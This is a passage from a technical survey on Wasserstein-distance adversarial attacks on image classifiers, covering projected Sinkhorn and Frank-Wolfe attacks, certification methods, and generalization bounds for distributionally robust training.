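The WRM theorem bounds the gradient of the true robust objective but not its value. The lazy-regime theorems bound the value of a loss, but unless an oracle supplies the attack, that loss is measured under the attack used in training.

| Result | Attack | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues (WRM) | Penalised | Smooth loss; penalty larger than the loss's curvature in the input | Gradient of the robust objective goes to zero, up to the attacker's error |
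| Wang and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$ ball | Smooth loss that is strongly concave over the ball | Same, with the error measured by the stationarity criterion |
| Gao and colleagues | Any attack within given sets on the unit sphere | Width of order $R^9H^{16}/\nu^7$ and at least $d^2$; projection | Training-attack loss within $\nu$ of the best robust loss near initialisation |
| Zhang and colleagues | $\ell_2$ ball on the unit sphere | Separated data; width polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\nu)^{1/s}$ | Training-attack loss at most $\nu$ |
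| Li and Telgarsky | General sets within the unit ball | Worst-case oracle; wide two-layer network; early stopping | Robust test loss close to the best possible |

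## Attacks that move pixel mass within an image

The image attack of Wong and colleagues applies the Wasserstein budget to the brightness within a single picture. For an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values scaled to sum to 1, a transport plan is an $n\times n$ table $\Pi$ of nonnegative numbers, where $\Pi_{ij}$ is the mass sent from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$ and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between them. The ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains every image $z$ for which some plan satisfies

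$$\Pi\mathbf 1=x,\qquad \Pi^\top\mathbf 1=z,\qquad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\varepsilon$$

Suppose the six-pixel image described earlier is a row with values 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Shifting it one pixel to the right has a transport cost of 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ size of 1, so the shifted row is inside a Wasserstein ball of radius 1 but outside an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.5. The reverse is true if every pixel is set to 0.5, because the $\ell_\infty$ size is then only 0.5, but half the mass travels three pixels, for a transport cost of 1.5.

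Most experiments use radii of 0.1 or less, which are far too small to shift a whole image.

### Projection by Sinkhorn iterations

PGD must return each altered image to the ball. Clipping is enough for an $\ell_\infty$ ball. For a Wasserstein ball, the attacker must find the image in the ball closest to the altered image $w$, along with the transport plan. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so its plan has over a million entries.

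Wong and colleagues make this faster by adding an entropy term to the squared distance:

$$\min_{z,\Pi}\;\tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2+\tfrac1\lambda\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}$$

The term favours plans that spread mass over many pixels. The solution has the form $\Pi_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\,v_j$, where $\psi$ sets the penalty on distance. The algorithm, projected Sinkhorn, repeats three updates: it rescales the rows so that each pixel sends out the mass it holds, rescales the columns to fit the projected image, and adjusts $\psi$ to bring the transport cost within the budget. It also lets mass move only within a 5×5 window around its pixel, which cuts the number of entries in the plan from $n^2$ to $25n$.

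In 2019, the Wasserstein attack at radius 0.1 reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%. The same attack reduced the accuracy of a network certified against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 2/255 only from 66% to 61%. A network adversarially trained against the Wasserstein attack had 80.7% accuracy on clean images and 76% under attack at radius 0.1.

The result for the certified network suggests that $\ell_\infty$ robustness can carry over to Wasserstein attacks, but it may not always do so. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) tested networks trained on $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ examples to undo attacks, and found the Wasserstein attack harder for them to undo. The 61% is also only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and it came from a weak attack.

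### What the entropy term costs

*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) tested projected Sinkhorn on two random vectors 0.797 apart. Projecting one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other should leave them exactly 0.5 apart, but the method left them 0.267 apart. With a ball of radius 1, the vector was already inside and should not have moved, yet the distance fell to 0.356. Weakening the entropy term raised the distance at radius 0.5 from 0.267 to 0.437, but increased the number of iterations from 28 to 205. Weakening it further caused numerical errors.

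This error accumulates during an attack. Each projection pulls the image back towards the centre of the ball, so a small gradient step makes almost no progress. On MNIST images with a budget of 0.5, the attack used only 0.11 on average.

Wong and colleagues observed that Wasserstein perturbations follow the shapes in an image, unlike $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the entropy term, which makes every pixel spread its mass over its neighbours. The flows cancel in areas of even brightness and leave a net change only at edges. Their more accurate attacks move just a few pixels, and the shapes reappear when they increase the entropy term.

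### Exact projection and the Frank-Wolfe method

Wu and colleagues search over transport plans and sum a plan's columns to get the attacked image. They replace the limit on distance with a penalty, which splits the projection into a separate, easy problem for each row of the plan. Bisection then finds the penalty weight that meets the limit, usually in 15 steps.

Their other attack uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection. At each iteration it replaces the loss by its linear approximation and finds the feasible plan $\hat\Pi$ that maximises this approximation. It then moves the current plan part of the way there:

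$$\Pi^{t+1}=(1-\eta_t)\,\Pi^t+\eta_t\,\hat\Pi,\qquad \eta_t=\tfrac{2}{t+1}$$

Because the feasible set is convex, the new plan stays within budget.

The linear problem again reduces to finding a multiplier $\lambda$. The mass at each pixel $i$ moves to the pixel $j$ where the gradient of the loss minus $\lambda C_{ij}$ is largest. But $\lambda$ alone may not determine the transport plan. Suppose one pixel holds all the mass, its neighbour has a gradient higher by 2, and the budget is 0.1. If $\lambda$ is below 2, all the mass moves, which exceeds the budget, and if it is above 2, none does. At exactly 2, moving any fraction of the mass gives the same value, so $\lambda$ does not identify the correct plan, which is to move 10%.

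Wu and colleagues resolve such ties with a small entropy term of weight $\tau$, which makes the share of mass that moves equal to $1/(1+e^{(\lambda-2)/\tau})$ in this example. They use $\tau=0.001$, so the share is 10% when $\lambda$ is about 2.002. Entropy is much less harmful here than in projected Sinkhorn, because it only slightly blurs the choice of direction.

On the standard CIFAR-10 network, the attack with exact projection reduced accuracy to 3.4% at radius 0.005, while projected Sinkhorn reduced it only to 65.6%, even after tuning. Wong and colleagues had needed a radius of 0.1 to reduce accuracy to about 3.4%.

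### Corrections to the budget

In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) found that the definition of the Wasserstein ball places no limit on uniform dimming, because it scales every image to total mass 1. They divided all pixel values of the MNIST test images by 30, a change with Wasserstein distance zero, and the network that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained misclassified 86% of the dimmed images. Hu and colleagues therefore require the attack to preserve total brightness. The algorithm of Wong and colleagues already preserved it, so the correction affects the definition more than the published accuracies.

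A second problem is that the projection can make a pixel brighter than the maximum, and clipping the excess destroys mass and may push the image outside the ball. This rarely mattered for the original attack, which often used less than half its budget. When Hu and colleagues combined stronger gradient steps with the old projection and clipping, the images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and sometimes by over 200%. Their constrained Sinkhorn iteration enforces the maximum pixel value within the projection, while Wu and colleagues enforce it with a separate projection at the end of the attack.

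Hu and colleagues also replaced the sign of the gradient with the gradient itself and took larger steps. At a radius of about 0.13 on MNIST, the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' defended network fell from 94% under the original attack to 39% under the new one. Larger steps alone reduced it only to 88%.

### Networks that overfit the weaker attack

Wu and colleagues also trained networks against Frank-Wolfe attacks. The table gives accuracies under three attacks. For projected Sinkhorn, it gives the lowest accuracy across the settings tried.

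| Dataset and training | Radius | Projected Sinkhorn | Exact projection | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MNIST, projected Sinkhorn | 0.5 | 86.5% | 0.6% | 39.6% |
| MNIST, Frank-Wolfe | 0.5 | 86.8% | 59.7% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, projected Sinkhorn | 0.005 | 81.0% | 42.2% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Frank-Wolfe | 0.005 | 80.1% | 56.8% | 62.6% |

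Training against Frank-Wolfe raised accuracy under the strongest of the three attacks from 0.6% to 59.7% on MNIST and from 41.2% to 56.8% on CIFAR-10. The training radii also differed, so the attack algorithm may not explain the whole gain. On MNIST, for example, Wu and colleagues trained at a radius of 0.3, while Wong and colleagues had used radii from 0.1 to 2.1.

The MNIST network trained on projected Sinkhorn attacks appears to have overfitted to them. At radius 0.1, an attack using exact projection reduced its accuracy to 1.1%, compared with 63.4% for the network that had no adversarial training. Hu and colleagues also suspected overfitting to the attack and compared it to catastrophic overfitting. The CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, remained far more accurate than the undefended one even under the strongest attack.

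The 39.6% in the table is another sign of a failed attack. Frank-Wolfe reduced the same network's accuracy to 4.8% at radius 0.1, and the true worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to the final correction for pixel range. Without that correction, accuracy falls steadily.

### Translations, rotations and blur

One reason for using Wasserstein distance was to capture natural changes to images, such as small translations. Hu and colleagues found that training against their attack rarely helped with such changes. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network classified 79.1% of digits correctly after a 20-degree rotation, compared with 91.9% for the standard network. The clear exception was a mild blur on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised accuracy from 35.1% to 69.5%.

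Translating an MNIST digit by 5% of the image width has an average transport cost of 1.0, and at about that radius the trained network kept only 14% accuracy under attack. The Wasserstein ball of that radius also contains many changes that look nothing like a translation, and a network must resist all of them to be guaranteed robust to the few that occur naturally.

### Why the convergence proofs do not carry over

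The ball of images and the ball of distributions in a distributional attack are both convex, but the attacker's objective behaves differently on each. The average loss is linear in the distribution, so a mixture of two distributional attacks achieves the average of their losses. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues accordingly treat the penalised attack as maximising a concave functional over distributions. But mixing two attacked images produces a third image, whose loss may be lower than that of either original.

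Suppose all the mass of a three-pixel image starts in the middle pixel. The attacker moves $a$ to the left pixel and $b$ to the right, and the loss is $(a-b)^2$. With a budget of 0.2, moving 0.2 to one side gives a loss of 0.04. The average of the left and right attacks moves 0.1 each way, which uses the same budget but gives a loss of zero. A distributional attacker could use the left attack on half the copies of the image and the right attack on the other half, for an average loss of 0.04. Gradient ascent that starts at the clean image stays there, because the gradient is zero.

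Wu and colleagues claim that projected gradient ascent finds the global maximum only when the loss is concave in the image. Otherwise, they claim that it finds a stationary point, which in this example could be the clean image.

In WRM, replacing the budget with a penalty helps because squared distance supplies curvature. It does not help in the same way here, because the least transport cost on a fixed pixel grid is the value of a linear program. That cost is piecewise linear in the attacked image, so it cannot cancel the curvature of the loss. In the three-pixel example, moving a share $s$ to one side gives a penalized gain of $s^2-\gamma s$. The optimal attack moves nothing when $\gamma>1$ and everything when $\gamma<1$, so a small change in the penalty or the loss can switch it from moving nothing to moving everything, or the reverse.

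The regret argument for fixed balls still works when the loss is convex in the weights, since it only requires the attacked images to stay inside the ball. But the argument bounds the loss under the attack used in training, so the bound is little evidence of robustness when that attack is as weak as projected Sinkhorn was on MNIST.

### Certificates

Many certification methods compute an interval for each pixel and pass the intervals through the network. This fails for Wasserstein balls. If an image's pixel values sum to 100, emptying a pixel of value 1 into a dark neighbour changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of only 0.01. Almost any pixel near the digit can therefore take almost any value on its own, but all the pixels share one budget, which the intervals don't account for.

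*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) avoids intervals by describing a change to an image as flows of mass between adjacent pixels. If the distance between pixels is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them, the $W_1$ distance between two images is the smallest sum of absolute flows that turns one into the other. In the six-pixel shift, a third of the mass crosses each of three boundaries, so the flows sum to 1. An $\ell_1$ certificate for the flows therefore gives a Wasserstein certificate for the image.

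To obtain one, they add random Laplace noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every flow and let the classifier vote over many noisy copies. If the winning class has probability $p>\tfrac12$, no attack can change the result within a radius of

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma}{4}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\rho$ uses the Euclidean pixel distance of Wong and colleagues. With $\sigma=0.01$ and $p=0.995$, the radius is about 0.013. More noise increases the factor $\sigma$ but lowers $p$.

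Noise on flows damages an image less than independent noise on pixels, because flows inside a region leave its total brightness unchanged. For a $k\times k$ patch, the variance of the total brightness grows with the perimeter, $4k$, instead of the area, $k^2$. On MNIST, the best median certified radius was 0.0132 with flow noise and 0.0062 with pixel noise. On CIFAR-10, the best median with flow noise was 0.00022, about a twentieth of the radius at which the attack with exact projection had brought the standard network's accuracy close to zero.

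Levine and Feizi found that the median radius their MNIST network withstood in practice was about a hundred times the median certified radius. They tested the network with Wong and colleagues' attack, which is weak, so the true gap is probably smaller.

Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, use the same flows without adding noise. The map from flows to images is affine, so they absorb it into the network's first layer and apply existing $\ell_1$ verifiers to the result. The $\ell_1$ ball is larger than necessary because it includes flows that would make some pixels negative. Removing these flows leaves a convex polytope, and a verifier that could always determine whether this polytope contains an adversarial example would give the exact Wasserstein radius. This makes the optimisation problem harder, and even an MNIST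 image has 1,512 flow variables.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) later extended the attack from images to time series. In one dimension, the flow between two normalised signals is unique, so a $W_1$ ball corresponds to an $\ell_1$ ball of flows, apart from flows that would produce negative values.

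## Generalization under distributional attacks

Convergence concerns the training set, but a model also has to withstand attacks on new data, which come from an unobserved distribution $P$. The trainer has only $n$ examples, and the empirical distribution $P_n$ puts mass $1/n$ on each. A distributional attack perturbs $P_n$ in training and $P$ in use, so a generalization theorem has to relate the worst-case losses over two Wasserstein balls, one centered at $P_n$ and the other at $P$.

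### A ball large enough to contain the true distribution

The most direct argument makes no assumptions about the model. Suppose $W_p(P,P_n)\le r$. By the triangle inequality, every distribution within $\varepsilon$ of $P$ is within $\varepsilon+r$ of $P_n$. The robust loss on new data at radius $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most the robust training loss at radius $\varepsilon+r$. When $\varepsilon=0$, this means the ordinary test loss is at most the robust training loss at radius $r$.

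In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Rui Gao (2020; not the Gao of the wide-network theorem) credits Esfahani and Kuhn with the first finite-sample guarantee of this kind. Their radius $r$ is of order $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$ for inputs of dimension $d$.

The radius shrinks slowly because a transport plan has to carry all the mass of $P$ to just $n$ points. Let $P$ be uniform on the unit cube, and let $v_d$ be the volume of the unit ball. At most a fraction $n v_d t^d$ of the cube lies within distance $t$ of an example, so the average distance to the nearest example, and with it $W_1(P,P_n)$, is at least

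$$\frac{d}{d+1}\,(n v_d)^{-1/d}$$

| Input dimension $d$ | $n^{-1/d}$ at $n=50{,}000$ | Lower bound on $W_1$, one example | Lower bound on $W_1$, 50,000 examples | Data needed to halve $n^{-1/d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 1,024 times as much |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 7.67 | 7.59 | about $10^{301}$ times as much |

At $d=1{,}000$, having 50,000 examples instead of one lowers the bound by 1%. To cover attacks of radius 0.5, the training attacker would need a radius of at least 8.09. Two random points in this cube are about 12.9 apart. With two equally common classes, the attacker could pair each example with one from the other class and move both to the midpoint. Each example would move about 6.5 on average, which is within the attacker's radius. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless because no classifier could do better than guessing against this attacker.

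*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) uses the same approach with a sharper estimate of how far the loss can rise inside a ball. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest rise in loss an attacker can cause by moving any one training example by at most $t$. A transport plan raises the average loss by at most the average of $\Delta$ over the distances it moves mass. Let $C$ be the smallest concave function that lies on or above $\Delta$. By Jensen's inequality, a $W_1$ attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ raises the average loss by at most $C(\varepsilon)$. For other values of $p$, the same argument applies to $\Delta$ as a function of $t^p$.

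This certificate does not require a Lipschitz constant. For example, if the loss rises like $\sqrt t$, its slope is infinite at zero, so a Lipschitz bound fails, but the certificate is still $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

In the earlier example with inputs 1 and 7, loss $x^2$ and a $W_2$ radius of 1, the input 7 gives $\Delta(t)=14t+t^2$. As a function of $u=t^2$, this is $14\sqrt u+u$, which is already concave, so the certificate is $25+15=40$. The exact worst case is 36. The certificate overshoots because it treats the input 1 as if it were as vulnerable as 7. Chu also proves a lower bound that uses each example's own rise in loss. Here it gives 34, the loss under the pointwise attack.

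Chu's framework also yields a generalization bound, with a transport budget of order $n^{-1/d}$ in place of the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate. Chu argues that the bound is still useful for some over-parameterized networks. This is plausible because the bound does not depend on the number of weights, but it requires the data dimension $d$ to be low.

### Sinha and colleagues' certificate

The true distribution does not have to lie in the ball. By duality, for every $\gamma\ge0$, the worst expected loss over a ball of budget $\rho$ around $P$ is at most $\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]$. The attack enters this bound only through the average of $\phi_\gamma$, which leaves the usual learning theory question of whether an average over $n$ examples is close to the average over $P$ for all weights at once.

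One standard approach is to count functions. The covering number of a class at scale $\eta$ is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within $\eta$ of one of them at every input. If the logarithm of this number is small compared with $n$, training averages are close to true averages across the whole class.

Taking the robust surrogate does not increase the covering number. Suppose the losses of two models, with weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$, differ by at most $\eta$ at every input. The penalty does not depend on the weights, so the attacker's objectives for the two models also differ by at most $\eta$ at every point the attacker might choose. Their highest values can then differ by no more than that:

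$$\big|\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)-\phi_\gamma(\theta';z_0)\big|\le\eta$$

A set of functions that covers the losses therefore yields an equally large set that covers the surrogates.

Theorem 3 of Sinha and colleagues rests on this fact. If the loss lies between $-M$ and $M$, then with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, for all weights and all budgets,

$$\sup_{P':\,W_c(P',P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{P'}[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]+\epsilon_n(t)$$

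If the model has $k$ weights confined to a set of diameter $D$, and the loss is Lipschitz in the weights with constant $L$, then the covering number is at most $(1+LD/\eta)^k$. Its logarithm is proportional to $k$, so the error $\epsilon_n$ is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, plus a term of order $\sqrt{t/n}$ for the confidence level.

For a linear model with 1,000 inputs, $k=1{,}000$ weights and $n=50{,}000$ examples, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is 0.14, and four times as much data halves it. The direct route needed $2^{1000}$ times as much data for the same reduction. But for a network with a million weights trained on the same data, $\sqrt{k/n}\approx4.5$, before including any constants. Sinha and colleagues concede that these bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

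The theorem is stated for all $\gamma$ at once, but the proof treats $\gamma$ as fixed. Letting $\gamma$ vary means covering one more parameter, which adds little to the bound. The error term also has a factor of $\gamma$ that doesn't come from the covering argument and doesn't appear in the corollary for $k$ weights.

For a given $\gamma$, the certificate is tightest at the radius the attack reaches on the training data, where $\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\phi_\gamma]$ equals the worst-case training loss. In Sinha and colleagues' plots for synthetic data and MNIST, the certificate lies just above the worst-case test loss near that radius. The plotted certificate omits $\epsilon_n$, so the plots are evidence that duality loses little but do not test the statistical bound.

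A held-out test set gives a generalization bound whose error term does not depend on the number of weights. Duality holds for any distribution, including the empirical distribution of the test examples, and Sinha and colleagues suggest using it there to bound the damage an attacker could do to those examples. The result also extends to new data, because after training only the average of one function has to be estimated. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$ and the tester picks $\gamma$ in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of about $0.012M$ for 10,000 test examples at 95% confidence.

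### The same bound for a pointwise attack

Nothing in the covering argument depends on the penalty being large or the loss being smooth. It works equally well for a fixed ball. If two losses differ by at most $\eta$ everywhere, their maxima over the ball around any input also differ by at most $\eta$:

$$\Big|\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x+\delta,y)-\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta';x+\delta,y)\Big|\le\eta$$

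The robust loss under a pointwise attack therefore also generalizes at a rate of $\sqrt{k/n}$, for any norm and any radius. In *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Shen (2026) obtain the pointwise attack as a special case of their theory and find that it does not increase the covering number.

The rate in Theorem 3 comes from counting weights, which is too coarse to reflect the attack, so the rate is not a benefit of a weaker attacker. Bounds based on the norms of the weights do depend on the attack, including the attacker's choice of norm.

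The penalty makes the certificate easier to compute. The training term in both bounds contains a supremum, which gradient ascent finds reliably when $\gamma>L_{zz}$. For a deep network and a fixed ball, PGD gives only a lower bound on the supremum, but the theorem requires an upper bound.

### Why the achieved radius needs a large penalty

Theorem 4 of Sinha and colleagues shows that the radius a penalised attack reaches on the training data generalises to new data. For a model with $k$ weights and $n$ training examples, the average transport cost on the training set differs from the average over $P$ by order $\sqrt{k/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor, uniformly over the weights. The theorem assumes bounded inputs, the smoothness conditions used for WRM, and either a Lipschitz transport cost or a bounded loss that is Lipschitz in the input.

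Unlike Theorem 3, this result requires $\gamma>L_{zz}$. The surrogate is a maximum value, which changes little when the loss changes little. The transport cost depends on where that maximum occurs, and this location can jump. In the logistic example with $\gamma=0.5$, $w=2$ and $x_0=2$, the attacker does equally well at $1.915$ and $-1.915$, but the transport cost is 0.004 at the first point and 7.66 at the second. A tiny change in $w$ can therefore switch the attacker's choice and change the transport cost by a factor of about 2,000, while the surrogate barely changes.

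When $\gamma$ exceeds $L_{zz}$, the best response moves by at most $L_{z\theta}/(\gamma-L_{zz})$ times the change in the weights, so a sufficiently fine grid of weights covers all the transport-cost functions. The grid spacing must be proportional to $\gamma-L_{zz}$, so a penalty just above the threshold needs a very fine grid. In the logistic example, going from $\gamma=3$ to $\gamma=1.01$ divides the spacing by 200, which adds at most 5.3 per weight to the logarithm of the covering number. This increase is modest, but the argument fails when $\gamma$ reaches $L_{zz}$.

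The achieved radius may still generalize when the penalty is below the threshold. For a single fixed model, the radius is an average of bounded transport costs, so it converges at the usual rate for any penalty. The proof needs smoothness only to make the result hold for all weights at once.

### Fixing the radius in advance

Lee and Raginsky (2018), in *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, studied the fixed-radius version at the same time as Sinha and colleagues' work. For Lipschitz losses on a bounded domain, they bounded how far the trained model's robust test loss exceeds the lowest achievable in its model class. When the radius is fixed, the dual problem minimises over the penalty instead of taking it as given, so the covering argument has to handle every penalty that could be optimal.

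Those penalties grow as the radius shrinks. In the example with inputs 1 and 7, the optimal penalty is $1+5/\varepsilon$, and in general it can be of order $\varepsilon^{-(p-1)}$. Lee and Raginsky's bound therefore contains a term of order $1/(\sqrt n\,\varepsilon^{p-1})$. For $p=2$, shrinking the radius by a factor of ten makes this term ten times larger, even though the attacker is weaker.

Birrell and Shen remove the dependence on the radius. They observe that all very large penalties are nearly equivalent, because under any of them the attacker can move the inputs almost nowhere. If the loss is Lipschitz in the input with constant $L_x$ and the cost is squared distance, the surrogate with penalty $\gamma$ exceeds the ordinary loss by at most $L_x^2/(4\gamma)$. One function therefore covers all penalties above a cutoff, and a finite grid covers the rest.

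With $L_x=1$, a maximum transport cost of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the cutoff is 25 and the cover needs at most 1,251 functions for each loss function. This adds about 7 to the logarithm of the covering number. The increase from the unknown penalty is negligible, because a thousand weights with $LD/\eta=100$ already contribute about 4,600.

Their guarantee for the trained model requires a loss between 0 and $\beta$ that is Lipschitz in the input, a convex input domain, and a bound on every finite transport cost. The robust test loss then exceeds the best in the class by at most

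$$4D_n+\epsilon^{\mathrm{opt}}+s$$

with probability at least $1-\exp(-s^2n/2\beta^2)$, less the probability that the optimiser fails. Here $D_n$ measures the complexity of the class and is again of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ weights, up to logarithms. The optimisation error $\epsilon^{\mathrm{opt}}$ is how far the trainer stopped above the lowest robust training loss. With $\beta=1$ and 50,000 examples, $s$ is about 0.011 at 95% confidence.

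The theorem also covers attacks between the pointwise and penalised kinds. In these attacks, the attacker can move an input up to a distance $\delta$ without penalty, and the penalty then grows with the distance beyond $\delta$. The attacker can therefore leave the ball of radius $\delta$ when an especially damaging input lies just outside it. Birrell and Shen cite experiments in which training with such soft limits improved robustness.

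A further extension lets the attacker reweight the examples as well as move them. The attacker first shifts mass towards some examples, at a price set by an $f$-divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ in the weights they give to the same points), and then transports the result. Training consequently concentrates on the examples that cause the most trouble. For classification, Birrell and Shen prove a similar bound, but its failure probability includes a term for each class,

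$$\exp\big(-2n(p_y-p_0)^2\big)$$

where $p_y$ is the frequency of class $y$ and $p_0$ is a positive constant below the smallest frequency. With ten equally common classes and 50,000 examples, these terms are negligible. A class with frequency 0.1% makes the failure bound larger than 0.9, which is no guarantee. This is probably an artefact of a crude tail inequality, since such a class would still have about 50 examples.

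### Letting the radius shrink

Gao uses the Wasserstein ball for another purpose. The test data are not under attack, and the attacker in training serves only to prevent overfitting. The question is how small the radius can be while the robust training loss still bounds the ordinary test loss. For $p$ between 1 and 2, and under suitable conditions on the data and the losses, Gao shows that a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is enough. With high probability, for all weights at once,

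$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\sup_{P':\,W_p(P',P_n)\le\rho_n}\mathbb{E}_{P'}[\ell(\theta;Z)]+\tilde O(1/n)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors.

A linear loss illustrates how such a small ball can work. Let the loss be $g\cdot z$ and the data be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions. The average loss over $n$ training samples differs from the true average by a random amount with standard deviation $\|g\|\sigma/\sqrt n$. An attacker with radius $\rho$ raises the training average by exactly $\rho\|g\|$. With a radius of $2\sigma/\sqrt n$, the attacked training average is therefore at least as large as the true average about 98% of the time, in any dimension.

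For the guarantee to cover all linear losses at once, the radius of the Wasserstein ball has to match the length of the error in the estimated mean, about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d=1{,}000$ and $n=50{,}000$, this is $0.14\sigma$. A new data point is about $41\sigma$ from the nearest example, so the true distribution is far outside the ball. The guarantee still holds because, for each linear loss, the ball contains a distribution on which the loss is at least as high as on the true one.

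Gao's general proof follows the same pattern. For $p=2$ and a loss with Lipschitz gradients, the attack raises the training loss by $\rho$ times the root mean square of the input gradient, up to an error of order $\rho^2$. Under conditions on the tails of the data distribution, a new concentration inequality shows that the sampling error also scales with the variation of the loss. With a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, the increase in training loss is large enough to cover the sampling error, up to a residual of order $1/n$.

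Later work removed the residual term. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, proved that the robust training loss can be an upper bound on the population loss at a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, for smooth losses on a bounded domain. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal Generalization Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, extended these exact guarantees to general transport costs and nonsmooth parametric losses, including those of ReLU networks.

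These radii are much smaller than the attack radii used in adversarial training. At 50,000 examples, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.0045, about a hundredth of the usual $\ell_2$ radius on CIFAR-10. A guarantee at that radius controls ordinary overfitting, and citing it as a guarantee against attacks would be a mistake.

### Classifiers without a fixed number of weights

All the bounds that avoid $n^{-1/d}$ rely on a limited class of models. Kim and Kwon remove that limit and let the classifier be any measurable function that assigns each input a probability for every class. The loss is the probability of a wrong answer, and a transport cost such as $(\|x-x'\|/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p>1$ penalizes the attacker. $R(P)$ denotes the lowest value that the learner can guarantee for the loss after the attack minus the transport cost.

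With no restriction on the classifier, regularity has to come from the attack. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives the right label at $x$. The attacker lowers it to

$$f^c(x)=\inf_{x'}\{f(x')+c(x,x')\}$$

where the right side includes the cost of the move. Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, the attacker never gains by paying more than 1, and so never moves further than $\varepsilon$. Within that distance the cost has slope at most $p/\varepsilon$. A small change in $x$ therefore changes $f^c(x)$ by at most $p/\varepsilon$ times as much, however irregular $f$ is. Kim and Kwon prove such a Lipschitz bound for a broad family of strictly convex costs.

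As $p$ grows, the cost approaches that of a pointwise attack and the constant $p/\varepsilon$ goes to infinity. Kim and Kwon show that in the limit, with unrestricted classifiers, a hard limit on distance can make the risk discontinuous. In their example, three classes each put a third of the mass on one point, at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the attacker can move each point by up to 1 in the $\ell_1$ norm. The attacker can move all three to the origin, where the best classifier is wrong two thirds of the time. If the third point starts any further out, it can no longer meet the other two, and the risk drops to one third. An arbitrarily small error in the data can therefore halve the risk, so the attack model affects generalization in this setting, unlike in that of Theorem 3.

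For the smoother costs, Kim and Kwon prove a central limit theorem. Let $g(x,y)$ be the value of $f^c(x)$ for the true label $y$ under the optimal classifier, and suppose that this function is unique. Then

$$\sqrt n\,\big(R(P_n)-\mathbb{E}R(P_n)\big)\;\to\;\mathcal N\big(0,\operatorname{Var}g(X,Y)\big)$$

The training risk fluctuates at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate in every dimension. Uniqueness holds for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports, provided the optimal attack doesn't match all the mass of both classes.

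Dimension still matters in this limit because the theorem centres $R(P_n)$ at its own expectation, which may differ from $R(P)$. That expectation is never higher than $R(P)$, because $R$ is an infimum of functions that are linear in the distribution, so any bias in the training risk is downward.

The bias can be large. Suppose inputs are uniform on the unit cube with $d=1{,}000$, each has label A with probability 0.6 independently of the input, and the attacker faces a squared cost with $\varepsilon=0.5$. No classifier can have a risk below 0.4. To confuse two training examples with different labels, the attacker moves both to their midpoint, which is worthwhile only if they are less than 0.71 apart. Random points in this cube are about 12.9 apart, so with 50,000 examples the training risk is almost certainly zero. The bias is then 0.4, about 180 times the standard deviation of 0.002 that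 the limit theorem predicts.

A second central limit theorem, centred at the population value, compares the risks under the training and true distributions after both are smoothed by adding noise to the inputs. The noise density must have more than $d/2$ integrable derivatives, which Gaussian noise satisfies in any dimension, and the data must have light enough tails. The theorem is asymptotic, so it gives no sample size at which the approximation becomes good, and it concerns the risk on noisy inputs.

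Kim and Kwon's finite-sample bound shows the dependence on dimension openly. Let $L_c$ be the Lipschitz constant that the cost supplies. The risk of the classifier learned from $n$ examples exceeds the optimum by at most

$$2\max(2,L_c)\,W_1(P,P_n)$$

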